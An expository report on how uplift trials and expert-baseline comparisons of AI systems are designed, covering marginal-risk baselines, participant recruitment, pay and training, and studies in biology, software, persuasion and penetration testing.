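The increase in risk from one model to the next can be even smaller when several companies are releasing models. Frontier Model Forum's *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025) calls the result "risk creep", in which many models each add a little risk but none crosses a threshold alone.

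### The argument over fixed and current comparators

Developers use "marginal risk" to mean the risk a model adds relative to a baseline. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* distinguishes between a baseline of technology that predates modern AI and one that includes the most dangerous models already available. It finds that developers don't consistently specify which baseline they use, and recommends that they do.

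The main argument for comparing a new model with what is currently available is that a company is responsible only for what its release changes. If an equally capable model is already free to download, withholding another one protects almost nobody. The Frontier Model Forum adds that a fixed standard could hold back careful developers while others proceed with weaker safeguards, and that threats change for reasons unrelated to AI.

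A new model may still add risk even if an existing one is equally capable. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, a GovAI brief (Williams, Dreksler et al., 2025), lists three further conditions for the new model to add no misuse risk: attackers must know about the existing model, be able to switch to it easily, and gain nothing from using both together. The brief rates the first two as questionable and the third as unlikely to hold. A company also has to judge a rival's capabilities and safeguards from outside, and it has a commercial reason to conclude that it can relax its own safeguards.

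The risks added by individual developers also don't sum to the total risk. *marginal risk is bs*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that with only three to ten leading developers, each one's added risk should be roughly a third to a tenth of the total. A commenter objects that if three developers each have an independent 80 per cent chance of causing a disaster, the total risk is 1 − 0.2³, or 99.2 per cent. Without any one of them it would be 96 per cent, so each adds only 3.2 percentage points. The arithmetic is right, but it strengthens the case against relying on added risk alone, because the three developers' added risks sum to only 9.6 percentage points of the 99.2 per cent total.

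Courts have faced a similar problem. Williams and colleagues describe a worker who became ill after exposure to asbestos at five mines, when exposure at any two would have been enough. Each mine's operator could argue that the worker would have become ill without exposure at that mine, yet some legal systems would hold all of the operators liable.

A threshold can become impossible to cross if the baseline includes current AI models. Meta's 2025 framework counted a model as critical only if a catastrophic scenario "would not occur without this particular model". Once two companies have equally capable models, neither model may meet that definition. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* warns that companies could also include the models they expect from competitors in the baseline, and that all of them could become reckless because they expect the others to be.

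Despite these objections, a new model probably adds little if the existing one is well known, easy to run without safeguards and at least as good at every part of the task. But a company would have to show this for each release.

Using the same comparator for every new model shows the total increase in what people can do with AI. If the control group's tools are updated instead, the baseline rises as ordinary tools improve, which Frontier Model Forum calls a "shifting goalpost". Each new model's relative effect may then stay flat or fall while its absolute capabilities become dangerous enough to require a response from society. Governments deciding whether to tighten controls on laboratory supplies, for example, need to know how much novices can now do, regardless of which company's model helped them.

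Critics reply that a fixed date becomes too rigid because, after a few years, every new model may cross the threshold. The test would then no longer distinguish releases that make matters worse from those that don't. A developer can deal with this by adding higher limits measured from the same starting point. In the five-system example, limits of 2 and 3 times the first system's rate would have separated the third system from the fifth.

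A harder objection is that a fixed baseline may require costly safeguards against a danger that competitors have already made unavoidable. The answer is to separate the measurement from the decision about safeguards. In 2025, the Frontier Model Forum reported that Anthropic compared a model without safeguards to a fixed 2023 baseline, and considered other developers' conduct only when deciding which safeguards to require. A company can still relax its safeguards this way, but it can't do so by reporting that the model is harmless.

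In other industries, comparators that change over time usually become stricter. One principle in European transport regulation requires a new system to be no more dangerous than the existing state of the art, so each safer design raises the standard for the next. AI models used as comparators instead become more dangerous with each generation. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) warns that using existing models as the baseline could lead to exponential growth in total risk. It particularly opposes judging an open-weight release against the developer's previous one, because nobody can reverse either release.

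A company has more reason to use a fixed comparator when deciding whether a model is dangerous, and more reason to use a current one when estimating what withholding that model would achieve. It should report both comparisons because both questions matter.

### What reporting both would cost

A trial that compares a new model with both no AI and the best existing model needs three groups. If the groups are equal in size, it needs 50% more participants than a trial with two groups. The Active Site trial, which took place in a laboratory, cost $1.9 million for 153 people, or about $12,400 each, while trials with written tasks cost far less. A third group of 76 people would have added at most about $0.9 million to the Active Site trial, and probably less, because the groups could have shared the laboratory and much of the preparation.

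The budget would be too small to detect small improvements over the previous model. At the same price per person, a group of 3,300 would cost about $41 million. A realistic trial could measure a large uplift over the no-AI group but could rule out only a large improvement over the previous model, so its report should give the confidence interval for each comparison.

Including a no-AI group in every trial costs more than comparing each model only with its predecessor and multiplying the ratios from successive trials, but it keeps errors from accumulating across trials. If four trials estimate their ratios independently and equally precisely, the product of the ratios has twice the standard error of a single ratio on a logarithmic scale.

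Researchers could also save money by keeping one open-weight model as a permanent comparator. They would store a copy with its settings and give it to a control group in every later trial. Each trial would still need new participants for that group, because users change over time. One interviewee told Paskov and colleagues that even the same people would perform differently six months later because they would be more familiar with AI.

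Human trials take months, so developers can't run a full one before every release, even with a generous budget. In *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, Vaccaro and colleagues suggest using past trials to learn how uplift varies with models' benchmark scores, then forecasting a new model's uplift from its own scores. Researchers would save human trials for spot checks and for models whose forecast exceeds a limit. The forecast would apply only to the comparator used in the original trials, so a developer that reports both comparisons would need two sets of forecasts. Few trials are available to learn from, and a formula based on five benchmarks can fit the results of five trials perfectly and still predict the sixth badly.

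## How participants are recruited, trained and paid

Random assignment makes the two groups in a trial similar to each other, but not to the people a capability threshold is about. Researchers can't recruit real attackers, so they use a proxy population of students, employees and contractors. How well these participants represent attackers depends on where they were recruited, what they were paid and how much practice they had with AI.

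### Stand-ins for attackers

Paskov and colleagues interviewed 16 practitioners, who discussed 16 uplift studies, seven of which tried to measure how AI might help someone cause serious harm. The studies relied mainly on convenience sampling, recruiting whoever was easy to reach through partner organisations, social media or direct approaches. One interviewee who studied legal work recruited law students because practising lawyers cost too much. Samples ranged from fewer than 20 people to nearly 5,000, with a median of 110, and only three studies had more than 1,000.

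If a trial splits 110 people evenly between a treatment group and a control group, and 10 per cent of the control group succeeds, AI would have to raise the success rate to about 31 per cent for the trial to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the effect. Paskov and colleagues point out that policy decisions often depend on rare or hostile behaviour rather than the average effect. If one person in 50 could turn AI's help into a working attack, a treatment group of 55 would have about a one in three chance of including no such person.

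If students stand in for attackers in a trial but are less determined, the trial may misjudge uplift, because determination probably changes how much AI helps. A determined attacker without AI might search for weeks until she finds what she could have got from a chatbot in a minute, so a trial with easily discouraged students would overstate the uplift. But she might also question the chatbot for weeks and learn far more from it than a student does in an afternoon, so the trial would understate it. One defence of proxy populations assumes that determination doesn't change how much AI helps. In that case, both groups of students would score too low, but the difference between them, which is the uplift, might still be about right.

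### The Los Alamos pilot

*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues, 2025) reports a pilot at Los Alamos National Laboratory, a US government research centre. The researchers recruited ten of the laboratory's employees who had never done practical biology. Five had ChatGPT (OpenAI's o1 model) and the internet, and five had only the internet. Over three days, each tried to insert a piece of DNA into bacteria so that they would produce proinsulin, which the body turns into insulin. Anyone who failed could try once more.

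| Measure of success | Internet only | With ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|
| Finished all three days at the first attempt | 1 of 5 | 3 of 5 |
| Finished within two attempts | 3 of 5 | 4 of 5 |
| Laboratory analysis confirmed proinsulin | 2 of 5 | 3 of 5 |

The ChatGPT group's success rate at the first attempt was three times the control group's, but after two attempts the groups differed by one person. The first-attempt gap is weak evidence, because if ChatGPT made no difference, chance would still produce a gap at least that large, in either direction, about half the time. A specialist also helped participants who got stuck, which probably raised the control group's results above what they would have achieved with the internet alone.

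Romero-Severson and colleagues concluded that uplift studies should describe how people use AI instead of aiming for statistical significance. They suggest setting the size of the treatment group by dividing 1 by the probability that an attacker gives up on the AI after a failure. If that probability is 1 per cent, the group would need at least 100 participants.

The rule treats 100 people making one attempt each as equivalent to one person making 100 attempts. But someone who keeps trying may learn from each failure or keep repeating the same mistake, and researchers can't observe either from single attempts by different people. A group of 100 could also miss a rare success. If AI enables 1 per cent of people to succeed, the group has only a 63 per cent chance of including at least one of them.

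Romero-Severson and colleagues also considered whether participants should resemble one another. A varied group shows how, for example, older and younger people use AI differently, but it needs many more participants. If scores in a mixed group vary twice as much as in a uniform one, a trial needs four times as many people to measure the average uplift as precisely. A uniform group is cheaper, but its result may apply only to similar people. They favour variety where a study can afford it and want researchers to record each participant's characteristics. They expect most future trials to use college students, who are likely to be well motivated and already familiar with AI.

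### What each kind of pay rewards

A participant on an hourly wage earns the same whether she succeeds or fails, so she has little to gain from breaking the rules. Zhang and colleagues could not rule out secret AI use by their control participants, but they argued that most of those who did the written tasks were hourly staff with no performance bonus, and so had "little to no incentive to cheat". But this pay also gave them little reason to spend another hour on a question that seemed hopeless. If people without AI gave up sooner, that would have increased the measured uplift.

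A bonus for finishing gives people a reason to stay. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* reports that Active Site's eight-week trial combined hourly pay with a completion bonus. In an invented example, 20 per cent of people who keep working to the end succeed without AI and 40 per cent succeed with it, and more of the control group gives up under hourly pay alone.

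| Pay | Control group that keeps going (%) | AI group that keeps going (%) | Control success (%) | AI success (%) | Risk ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hourly only | 50 | 80 | 10 | 32 | 3.2 |
| Hourly with completion bonus | 90 | 95 | 18 | 38 | 2.1 |

The AI is equally useful in both rows, but the bonus removes most of the difference in persistence. A real attacker's persistence might resemble either row. If AI helps mainly by stopping people from giving up, a bonus that keeps everyone working will hide that effect.

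Prizes for success come closest to reproducing an attacker's motivation, because the participant gains only if the plan works. But they make cheating more tempting, particularly for control participants who believe a chatbot would help them win, so a study that offers prizes needs stricter monitoring than one that pays by the hour. Romero-Severson and colleagues say that pay can attract people who care mainly about the money and approach the experiment differently. They also warn against paying so much that participants feel pressured to take part or indebted to the researchers.

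The bias from poor incentives is easier to predict when a study compares an AI system's own score with a human baseline. Bonuses don't affect the AI's score, so underpaid or bored participants can only make the AI look better.

### Persuaders who earned money by succeeding

In *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025) tried to avoid this bias by paying human persuaders for results. People took a ten-question quiz while chatting with a partner who tried to steer them towards a correct or an incorrect answer. Some partners were human and the rest were Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model. Each human persuader received £5, and the 50 most persuasive received another £10.

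When Claude argued for an answer, quiz takers chose it 67.5 per cent of the time, compared with 59.9 per cent when a human persuader did. Claude's lead was about 10 points for wrong answers and about 3 for right ones. In a follow-up, DeepSeek v3 led the same human persuaders by about 3 points overall, a difference that was not statistically significant.

Claude therefore still did better when the human persuaders were offered a bonus for success, but the bonus was small. With 354 persuaders competing for 50 bonuses, the average persuader could expect a bonus of about £1.40 for roughly half an hour's work, and anyone who doubted they would reach the top 50 had little reason to try harder. Human persuaders wrote an average of 14 words per question and Claude wrote 70. The difference may reflect low effort, or only the time people need to type. All the human persuaders had the same offer, so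 the experiment can't show how much the bonus improved their performance.

In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) offered much larger rewards. Their persuaders discussed policy questions by text with members of the British public. The researchers measured how far each conversation moved people's agreement on a 100-point scale, compared with a chat about a neutral topic.

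| Human persuaders | Hourly pay | Bonuses | Live practice | Human effect (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random online workers | £12 | £10 for the top tenth | None | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Top tenth of a persuasion tournament | £24 | Up to £1,000, plus about £8 a conversation | 3 hours | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite competitive debaters | £30 | Up to £1,000, plus about £8.50 a conversation | 1.5 hours | 8.3 | 4.6 |
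| 43 of those debaters after coaching | £30 | Up to £1,000, plus about £10 a conversation | 7 hours | 9.7 | 4.1 |

How persuasive an AI appears relative to people depends on which people it is compared with. AI moved opinions about 2.7 times as far as the random workers did, but only about 1.4 times as far as the coached debaters. A company that tested only the random workers, the cheapest group, could truthfully report that its system was nearly three times as persuasive as people.

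The halving of AI's lead can't be attributed to better pay alone, because the tournament had identified the most persuasive workers before they received the higher rate, and the debaters also chose the topics and had about eight paid hours to research them. After coaching, the returning debaters' results improved by about 1 point, which was not statistically significant, while their hourly rate and prizes stayed the same. To isolate the effect of pay, researchers would have to randomly assign persuaders of similar ability to receive either a flat fee or a bonus.

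### Developers who refused to work without AI

Even generous pay may not persuade people to give up a tool they rely on. This became a serious problem between two METR trials with software developers.

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports the earlier trial, in which 16 developers worked on large open-source projects they had contributed to for an average of five years. The developers submitted 246 real tasks, such as fixing bugs or adding features, and the researchers randomly decided for each task whether the developer could use AI. METR paid the developers $150 an hour. The researchers avoided a bonus for each completed task because developers might have split their work into smaller pieces or lowered their standards to finish sooner.

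Tasks took 19 per cent longer with AI, although the developers had expected it to cut their working time by 24 per cent and afterwards believed it had cut it by 20 per cent. Screen recordings showed AI use in only 3 of 54 tasks where the rules forbade it, too few to explain the slowdown, and at least one case seemed accidental.

METR began another trial in August 2025 with newer tools and lower pay. METR (2026) published the results for more than 800 tasks but described them as unreliable evidence of AI's effect.

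| Trial | Developers | Pay per hour | Change in working time with AI (confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2025 | 16 | $150 | 19% longer (2% to 39% longer) |
| Late 2025, returning developers | 10 | $50 | 18% shorter (38% shorter to 9% longer) |
| Late 2025, new developers | 47 | $50 | 4% shorter (15% shorter to 9% longer) |

During recruitment for the earlier trial, no developer objected to doing half of the work without AI, though one said afterwards that he would be unlikely to do it again. By late 2025, METR found that significantly more developers were declining to take part because they didn't want to work without AI. Between 30 and 50 per cent of those who did take part were holding back tasks for the same reason. One avoided tasks that he thought would take 2 hours with AI and 20 without it.

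The result is selection bias, meaning that the people and tasks in the study differ systematically from those it is supposed to represent. Suppose that AI saves 70 developers 10 per cent of their working time and saves another 30 developers 50 per cent. If they all do the same amount of work, the average saving is 22 per cent. If 20 of the 30 who benefit most refuse to join, the average among the remaining 80 is 15 per cent. The average falls further if those who join withhold the tasks on which AI would help them most.

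Randomisation can't correct for developers' choices about whether to join and which tasks to submit, because it happens after those choices are made. It still gives a fair comparison for the tasks in the study if developers complete them. But some developers were less likely to finish tasks they had to do without AI, and one completed none of those tasks, so that comparison was less fair too.

Developers' refusal to work without AI shows only that they believe it helps, and the earlier trial found that such beliefs can be badly wrong. Their predictions were still informative about which tasks suited AI. On tasks where they had predicted the largest savings, AI did not slow them down, and the slowdown grew as the predicted saving shrank. Leaving out the tasks that developers most wanted to do with AI would therefore probably make it look less useful. METR thinks its new estimates are probably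 lower bounds for these developers. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*, an outside reanalysis, estimates a 20 per cent speedup after adjusting for selection, compared with about 6 per cent in METR's data, but it deliberately uses assumptions that favour a large speedup.

METR also cut pay by two-thirds between the trials, so it can't tell exactly how many developers refused because of the lower rate. It attributes the refusals mainly to developers' growing expectations of AI. Its proposed remedies include shorter trials with higher pay, and assigning everyone the same fixed tasks. Fixed tasks prevent participants from withholding work but don't address refusals to join. Assigning each developer to use AI for either everything or nothing also stops them from choosing tasks based on whether they can use AI, but METR expects that more developers would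 refuse and that effects would be harder to detect.

Biology trials usually set the tasks themselves, so their main selection problem is who agrees to join. The Active Site trial excluded anyone who refused random assignment. People who use AI for everything may be unwilling to risk eight weeks without it, yet they could be the best available stand-ins for attackers skilled with AI.

### Practice with AI

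An interviewee from an AI company told Paskov and colleagues that a complete beginner with AI might gain little from it at first, but might succeed after six months of learning to use it. A trial that recruits beginners and doesn't train them may therefore understate what a practised user could do with the same model.

Zhang and colleagues' results suggest that users can leave much of an AI's help unused. On a test of molecular biology, novices with AI scored 25 per cent and AI alone scored 49 per cent, so the novices could have nearly doubled their score by copying the AI's answers. Some participants had worked on testing language models or writing prompts for them, so novices without that experience might have done worse.

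The evidence from METR's earlier trial is less clear. Only 44 per cent of the developers had previously used Cursor, the AI coding program that METR supplied, but AI slowed them down about as much as it slowed the others. Leaving out each developer's first eight tasks with AI also made little difference to the estimated slowdown. Only one developer initially reported more than 50 hours of experience with Cursor, and that developer appeared to work about 25 per cent faster with AI. A second developer later corrected his self-report, saying he had used Cursor for more than 100 hours before the trial. Including his tasks reduced the estimated speedup for highly experienced users to roughly zero.

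Becker and colleagues also note that regular AI users may lose some of their ability to work without it. They would then show a larger uplift because they do worse in the control condition, not because they do better with AI. To separate these explanations, researchers need to publish the results of both the AI group and the control group at each level of experience with AI, not only the difference between the groups.

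### What a short course changes

Many studies train participants to reduce the differences between them. METR gave each developer a 30-minute introductory call on the basic functions of Cursor, and later gave occasional tips. Before randomly assigning participants to groups, Active Site gave them all a four-hour course on using language models, which was not tied to any company's product.

If only the AI group takes a course on using chatbots, it also gets more attention and instruction than the control group, and people who dislike the course may drop out of that group alone. If everyone takes the course before random assignment, anyone who quits because of it leaves before being assigned to a group. A drawback is that the control group also learns how useful a chatbot can be, which may make secretly using one more tempting and more effective.

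A few hours of training can teach people to upload a document, ask follow-up questions and check an answer against another source. Other skills, such as knowing when a confident answer is likely to be wrong, come from months of daily use. A short course therefore raises the lowest level of skill more than the highest, and the measured uplift applies to people with that amount of training. To measure the effect of the course itself, researchers would have to give AI to two groups and train only one.

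### Sorting participants by experience

Training doesn't make everyone equally skilled, so researchers can also stratify. They divide participants into bands by their experience with AI, then randomly assign the people in each band to the treatment or control group. Suppose a trial has 20 participants, of whom 8 use AI every day. A simple random split into two groups of 10 has about a one in six chance of putting at least 6 of the 8 in one group, while stratification puts 4 in each.

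It also lets researchers adjust the result for a different population. If the uplift in band *i* is *uᵢ* and the band makes up a share *wᵢ* of that population, the average uplift is the sum of *wᵢuᵢ* over all bands.

If AI raises success by 5 percentage points among occasional users and by 20 among daily users, the average uplift in a sample of 60 per cent occasional and 40 per cent daily users is 0.6 × 5 + 0.4 × 20 = 11 points. If 90 per cent of plausible attackers used AI daily, the estimate for them would be 0.1 × 5 + 0.9 × 20 = 18.5 points. The second figure assumes that daily users in the trial resemble attackers who use AI daily, and reweighting cannot guarantee that they do. The estimates for each group are also less precise than the overall average because they come from fewer people.

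The bands require a reliable measure of skill. People's estimates of their own hours can be wrong, as the mistaken report of Cursor experience in METR's trial shows, and someone can use a chatbot every day without learning to check its answers. A short practical exercise before random assignment, in which everyone uses the same model on an unrelated problem, would probably be a better guide. Researchers can also recruit only people who reach a certain standard, or adjust for skill in the analysis. Paskov and colleagues' interviewees mentioned both approaches. A minimum standard makes the group more uniform, but the trial then provides no evidence about people below it.

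### Today's users and future skilled users

One interviewee told Paskov and colleagues that people often confuse two questions: how well people can use AI for a task now, and how well they could use the same model after several more years of practice. A trial with ordinary participants measures the first, but a company deciding whether to release a model often needs to know the second, because people may go on using the model long after the trial.

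In the invented example above, 11 points is the right estimate for people like those in the sample, and 20 points is closer to what they might gain once they all use AI daily. Neither figure is an upper limit, because the daily users may still be learning and perhaps none of them has practised on the dangerous task that the trial represents.

Researchers could approach that limit by recruiting people already skilled with AI but new to biology, by training a group for several weeks, or by having an AI specialist sit beside each novice and help with the questions. Each option makes the test less realistic. The specialist might recognise errors that a lone attacker would miss, and people who stay for weeks of training are probably more persistent than most. In tests with written answers, though not in laboratory work, researchers can use the AI's own score as a cheaper check, since a sensible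 user should usually do at least as well by accepting its answers.

A developer should therefore not treat the average result of lightly trained volunteers as the most its model could contribute, or present a result from specialists in prompting as what a typical user can do today. The gap between the two groups may shrink even if no one becomes more skilled, because AI agents such as those Sperisen and colleagues tested need only simple instructions.

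## Comparing AI systems with human experts

When a developer reports that an AI system "outperforms experts", the developer is usually comparing the system's score with a human baseline, not measuring uplift. The claim depends heavily on which experts the evaluators recruit, how many they recruit, how much time and pay the experts get, which tools they may use, and which single number is chosen to represent them all.

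### Average, percentile and best expert

Suppose ten experts take a test and score 22, 31, 35, 38, 41, 44, 47, 52, 68 and 92 per cent. An AI system scores 45 per cent.

| Human baseline | Value (%) | AI system's result |
|---|---|---|
| Median expert | 42.5 | 2.5 points above |
| Average of the experts | 47 | 2 points below |
| 90th percentile | 68 to 92, depending on the formula | at least 23 points below |
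| Best expert | 92 | 47 points below |

The system beats the median expert and outscores 60 per cent of the experts, but it scores below the expert average and less than half as high as the best person tested. The developer and a critic could each truthfully report only the comparisons that suit them. If the top scorer had declined to take part, the other nine would have averaged 42 per cent, and the system would have beaten the average as well.

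The right baseline depends on what the comparison is for. The median expert score is a sensible choice for judging whether a system could stand in for an ordinary specialist. Anthropic's threshold for novel weapons concerns world-leading specialists, so the average score of typical experts would be far too low a baseline for it. *STREAM (ChemBio)* asks developers to justify using any human statistic other than the mean or the measure they use for the model.

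The standard set by the "best expert" rises with the number of people tested. If researchers draw *n* experts at random from a large pool, the best of them will on average be better than *n*/(*n* + 1) of the pool. This average is two-thirds of the pool for two experts, three-quarters for three, and about 91 per cent for ten.

Luck also inflates the top score when each expert answers only a few questions. If 50 equally able experts each answer ten questions, with a 22 per cent chance of getting each one right, the top scorer will get at least five right about nine times in ten. An AI system would then have to score at least 50 per cent to match a "best expert" whose true ability is 22 per cent. Averages don't have this problem, because good and bad luck tend to cancel out.

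### Ten security professionals

*Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing* (Lin, Jones and colleagues, 2025) compares several AI agents with ten human professionals. Both groups searched for security flaws in a university network of about 8,000 machines, with the university's permission. The researchers scored each flaw by how hard it was to find and exploit and how much damage it could cause.

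The ten people scored between 25.4 and 111.4 points, with an average of 61.2 and a median of 59.0. The agents included two versions of ARTEMIS, a system the researchers built to coordinate several AI models.

| AI agent | Score | Against the average professional | Against the best professional | Professionals beaten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARTEMIS with a mixture of models | 95.2 | +34.0 | −16.2 | 9 of 10 |
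| ARTEMIS with GPT-5 | 53.2 | −8.0 | −58.2 | 5 of 10 |
| Codex with GPT-5 | 38.6 | −22.6 | −72.8 | 2 of 10 |
| CyAgent with Claude Sonnet 4 | 23.6 | −37.6 | −87.8 | 0 of 10 |
| CyAgent with GPT-5 | 19.4 | −41.8 | −92.0 | 0 of 10 |

Three other agents found nothing, two of them because they refused the task. The finding that AI beat nine of ten professionals comes from comparing the best of eight AI entries with every human. The average AI entry, counting the three zeros, scored 28.8 points, less than half the human average. The best agent is usually more relevant for estimating risk, since an attacker would avoid agents that fail. But the researchers chose the best agent using the same results they used to compare it with people, so its lead may partly be luck.

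The abstract of the ARTEMIS paper says that some versions of the agent cost $18 an hour, compared with $60 an hour for professional testers. The $18 version beat five of the ten professionals, while the version that beat nine of them cost $59 an hour.

The scoring formula also affected the ranking. The best agent came second overall and for the severity of the flaws it found, but third for technical complexity and for the number of valid findings. The mix of flaws in the network mattered too. Eight of the ten professionals found a serious flaw through a graphical interface that ARTEMIS struggled to use, but ARTEMIS broke into an old server that the professionals gave up on because their browsers would not load its page.

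Each professional agreed to work at least ten hours for a flat $2,000, so finding more flaws earned them nothing extra. They had access for four days, whereas most commercial tests last one to two weeks. To keep the comparison fair, the researchers counted only the first ten hours of ARTEMIS's 16-hour runs, but the top-scoring professional had prepared extensively before receiving a computer for the study. With equal preparation, the best agent might have come first.

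Lin and colleagues warn that the sample is too small for meaningful significance tests. If the ten were a random sample, beating nine of them would be consistent with beating anywhere from 56 per cent to nearly all such professionals. They were volunteers recruited through referrals and professional communities, so even that range may be too narrow. The models date from 2025, so the result is a poor guide to what agents can do now.

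### The Virology Capabilities Test

The best-known expert comparison in biology comes from the Virology Capabilities Test. OpenAI's o3, released in 2025, outscored 94 per cent of the expert virologists who took it. According to Zhang and colleagues, this held even within the virologists' own specialities.

Matching experts to questions in their specialties makes the comparison much harder for the AI, because it can no longer win by knowing a little about every specialty. Suppose a virologist answers 40 per cent of questions correctly in her specialty and 15 per cent elsewhere, and one question in ten falls within her specialty. She would score 17.5 per cent on the whole test, and a model that scored 25 per cent would beat her. If both answered only the questions in her specialty and the model still scored 25 per cent, she would beat it by 15 percentage points.

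Each question lists several statements, and a participant gets the point only by selecting all the true ones and no false ones. In the expert baseline that Zhang and colleagues use, the experts had not seen the questions before and spent 15 to 30 minutes on each. They could consult any source except AI models and colleagues, and they scored 22.2 per cent on average.

The marking rule explains much of the specialists' low score. If a question has seven statements and a person judges each correctly with probability *r*, independently of the others, she gets the whole question right with probability *r*⁷. A score of 22.2 per cent then corresponds to judging about 81 per cent of individual statements correctly. Someone guessing by coin toss would judge half the statements correctly but get fewer than one question in a hundred right.

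All-or-nothing marking magnifies small differences in knowledge, so a model can score twice as high as an expert without having twice the expert's knowledge of virology. This marking suits laboratory work to some extent, because one wrong choice can ruin an experiment.

A percentile also doesn't show how large the gap is between the model's score and the experts' scores, and its precision depends on how many experts took part. A model that beats 16 of 17 randomly chosen experts and a model that beats 94 of 100 have both beaten about 94 per cent of their sample. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the share of the wider profession the model would beat is about 71 to nearly 100 per cent in the first case and about 87 to 98 per cent in the second.

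The permitted sources do not include colleagues, which is an important omission. A virologist with a failed experiment would often ask a labmate, who may have made the same mistake before. The baseline measures specialists working alone under a time limit, which is a fair comparison with a model working alone but probably understates what a laboratory team knows.

### Novices with AI against experts

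Zhang and colleagues, from the data company Scale AI, SecureBio and several universities, used the same virology test to find out whether AI could help people with no biology background outscore the experts. Ten of the 57 participants had backgrounds such as English and film. They answered six sets of written and multiple-choice questions over two months and were paid $28 an hour. The other 47, who had science and programming backgrounds, mostly did one long coding or design task each and were paid $50 an hour.

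Participants with AI could use several models at once, including o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4, and compare their answers. Nearly 90 per cent of them showed no sign of trouble with the models' safeguards.

Participants did better with AI on seven of the eight sets of tasks. The 4.16-fold improvement in accuracy is an odds ratio, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 2.63 to 6.87. If 5 per cent of answers are correct without AI, that interval corresponds to between 12 and 27 per cent correct with AI, or 2.4 to 5.3 times as many, so even the low end is a large uplift.

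The exception was a long virology design task, on which the control group scored 58 per cent and the AI group 53. The researchers had given both groups the key scientific paper, which probably removed much of the advantage of having AI, consistent with the earlier example of supplied papers. They had also accidentally left part of the instructions out of one question. On one coding task, the AI group scored 78 per cent and the control group 17, while on another both scored zero.

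Expert scores were available for four of the eight sets, and novices with AI outscored the experts on three. The table shows two of those three and the one where the experts scored higher. Two novices attempted each question, and the last column assumes that both had AI and their answers were independent.

| Test | Questions | Novices with AI (%) | Experts (%) | Difference (points) | Rough 95% margin of error on the novices' score |
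|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virology Capabilities Test | 60 | 27.7 | 22.2 | +5.5 | ±8 |
| Human Pathogen Capabilities Test | 40 | 41.3 | 31.0 | +10.3 | ±11 |
| Molecular Biology Capabilities Test | 40 | 25.3 | 32.5 | −7.2 | ±10 |

All three differences are smaller than the margin of error, even before counting any uncertainty in the experts' scores. This calculation is crude, and the margins would be smaller if the experts answered exactly the same questions, because some of the variation would cancel out. But the results more firmly support the claim that novices with AI scored about as well as experts than the claim that they outperformed them. Scoring about as well is still remarkable, given that the same novices scored 5 per cent on the virology test without AI.

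### Time limits for novices and experts

In these three tests, the novices could spend up to an hour and a half on each question, three to six times as long as the experts had. The extra time may therefore explain part of the novices' apparent advantage over the experts.

Giving experts more time could have only a small effect, since novices without AI hardly improved as they went on working. But a specialist knows which papers to look for and can recognise a relevant detail, so she would probably make better use of another hour than a novice with a search engine. To match the AI, the experts would have needed one more correct answer in every 18 questions on the virology test and about one more in every ten on the pathogen test.

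The study's data could help settle this. Novices recorded their best answer every 30 minutes, so the researchers could compare the experts' final answers with the novices' answers at the half-hour mark. On the pathogen test, novices with AI improved over the session, so their lead over the experts would be smaller at 30 minutes than at the end. Giving experts 90 minutes would be more expensive but more informative, because a real attacker is unlikely to face a half-hour limit.

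A novice with AI who matches an expert's score may still be worse at judging which answers are right. When novices with AI reported being completely certain, they scored only about 45 per cent on average. Someone who acts on such answers in a laboratory has to know which to trust, and the test score doesn't measure that. A fuller comparison would also record how sure the experts were and how often they were right.

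### AI alone against novices with AI

The best model working alone beat the novices who had AI on most of the tests, not just the molecular biology test, on which AI alone scored nearly twice as high. On LAB-Bench, a set of questions about practical biology research, the model scored 60.5 per cent and the novices 42 per cent. The models also worked under stricter conditions, answering each question once without practice examples, while the novices could question several models for an hour or more.

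On the molecular biology test, AI alone also beat the experts. The experts' lead over novices with AI therefore came from how the novices used the models, and it could disappear once users learn to defer to the models. Zhang and colleagues found that novices who deferred more tended to score higher.

Novices with AI seemed to do better than AI alone on Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard questions from many fields. They scored 27.8 per cent, while the best model alone scored 21.1 per cent and the average model 10.7 per cent. Zhang and colleagues take this as a sign that human involvement helps on open-ended problems. The evidence is thin because there were only 18 questions, and five correct answers would give 27.8 per cent. A few participants had also found questions from this test posted in full online, so the researchers stopped collecting data for it early.

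Refusals can also distort the scores of AI systems tested alone. On the long virology design task, the researchers scored each refusal as zero, and two of the four models refused most or all of the prompts. The models' average therefore reflects their safeguards as well as their knowledge of virology.

### How long a task takes a professional

In software, researchers often compare AI with people by task length instead of by score, as does METR, whose trials with developers were described in the previous section. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) timed skilled professionals on tasks ranging from a few seconds to many hours, and ran AI models on the same tasks. A model's "time horizon" is how long people take to do the tasks that the model completes with a 50% success rate.

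If a task takes people a time *t* and a model has time horizon *h*, the researchers estimate the model's chance of success as

1 ÷ (1 + e^(−β(log *h* − log *t*))),

where β describes how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, the chance is exactly one half. OpenAI's o3 had a time horizon of about 110 minutes, and the best models' time horizons had been doubling roughly every seven months since 2019.

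An AI model's time horizon depends on whose completion times are used to measure task length. The professionals who were timed had about five years of relevant experience on average, but they were new to the project. In a side experiment on a small set of real problems from METR's own software, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintained it. The AI models' success rates were consistent with the contractors' times but lower than the maintainers' times would predict.

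If that ratio held for all tasks, o3's horizon of 110 minutes would shrink to between 6 and 22 minutes of a maintainer's time. At the rate of progress that Kwa and colleagues measured, a factor of 5 to 18 represents about 16 to 28 months of AI development. The answer to whether a model can replace a programmer would therefore be very different for a new contractor than for the person who wrote the software.

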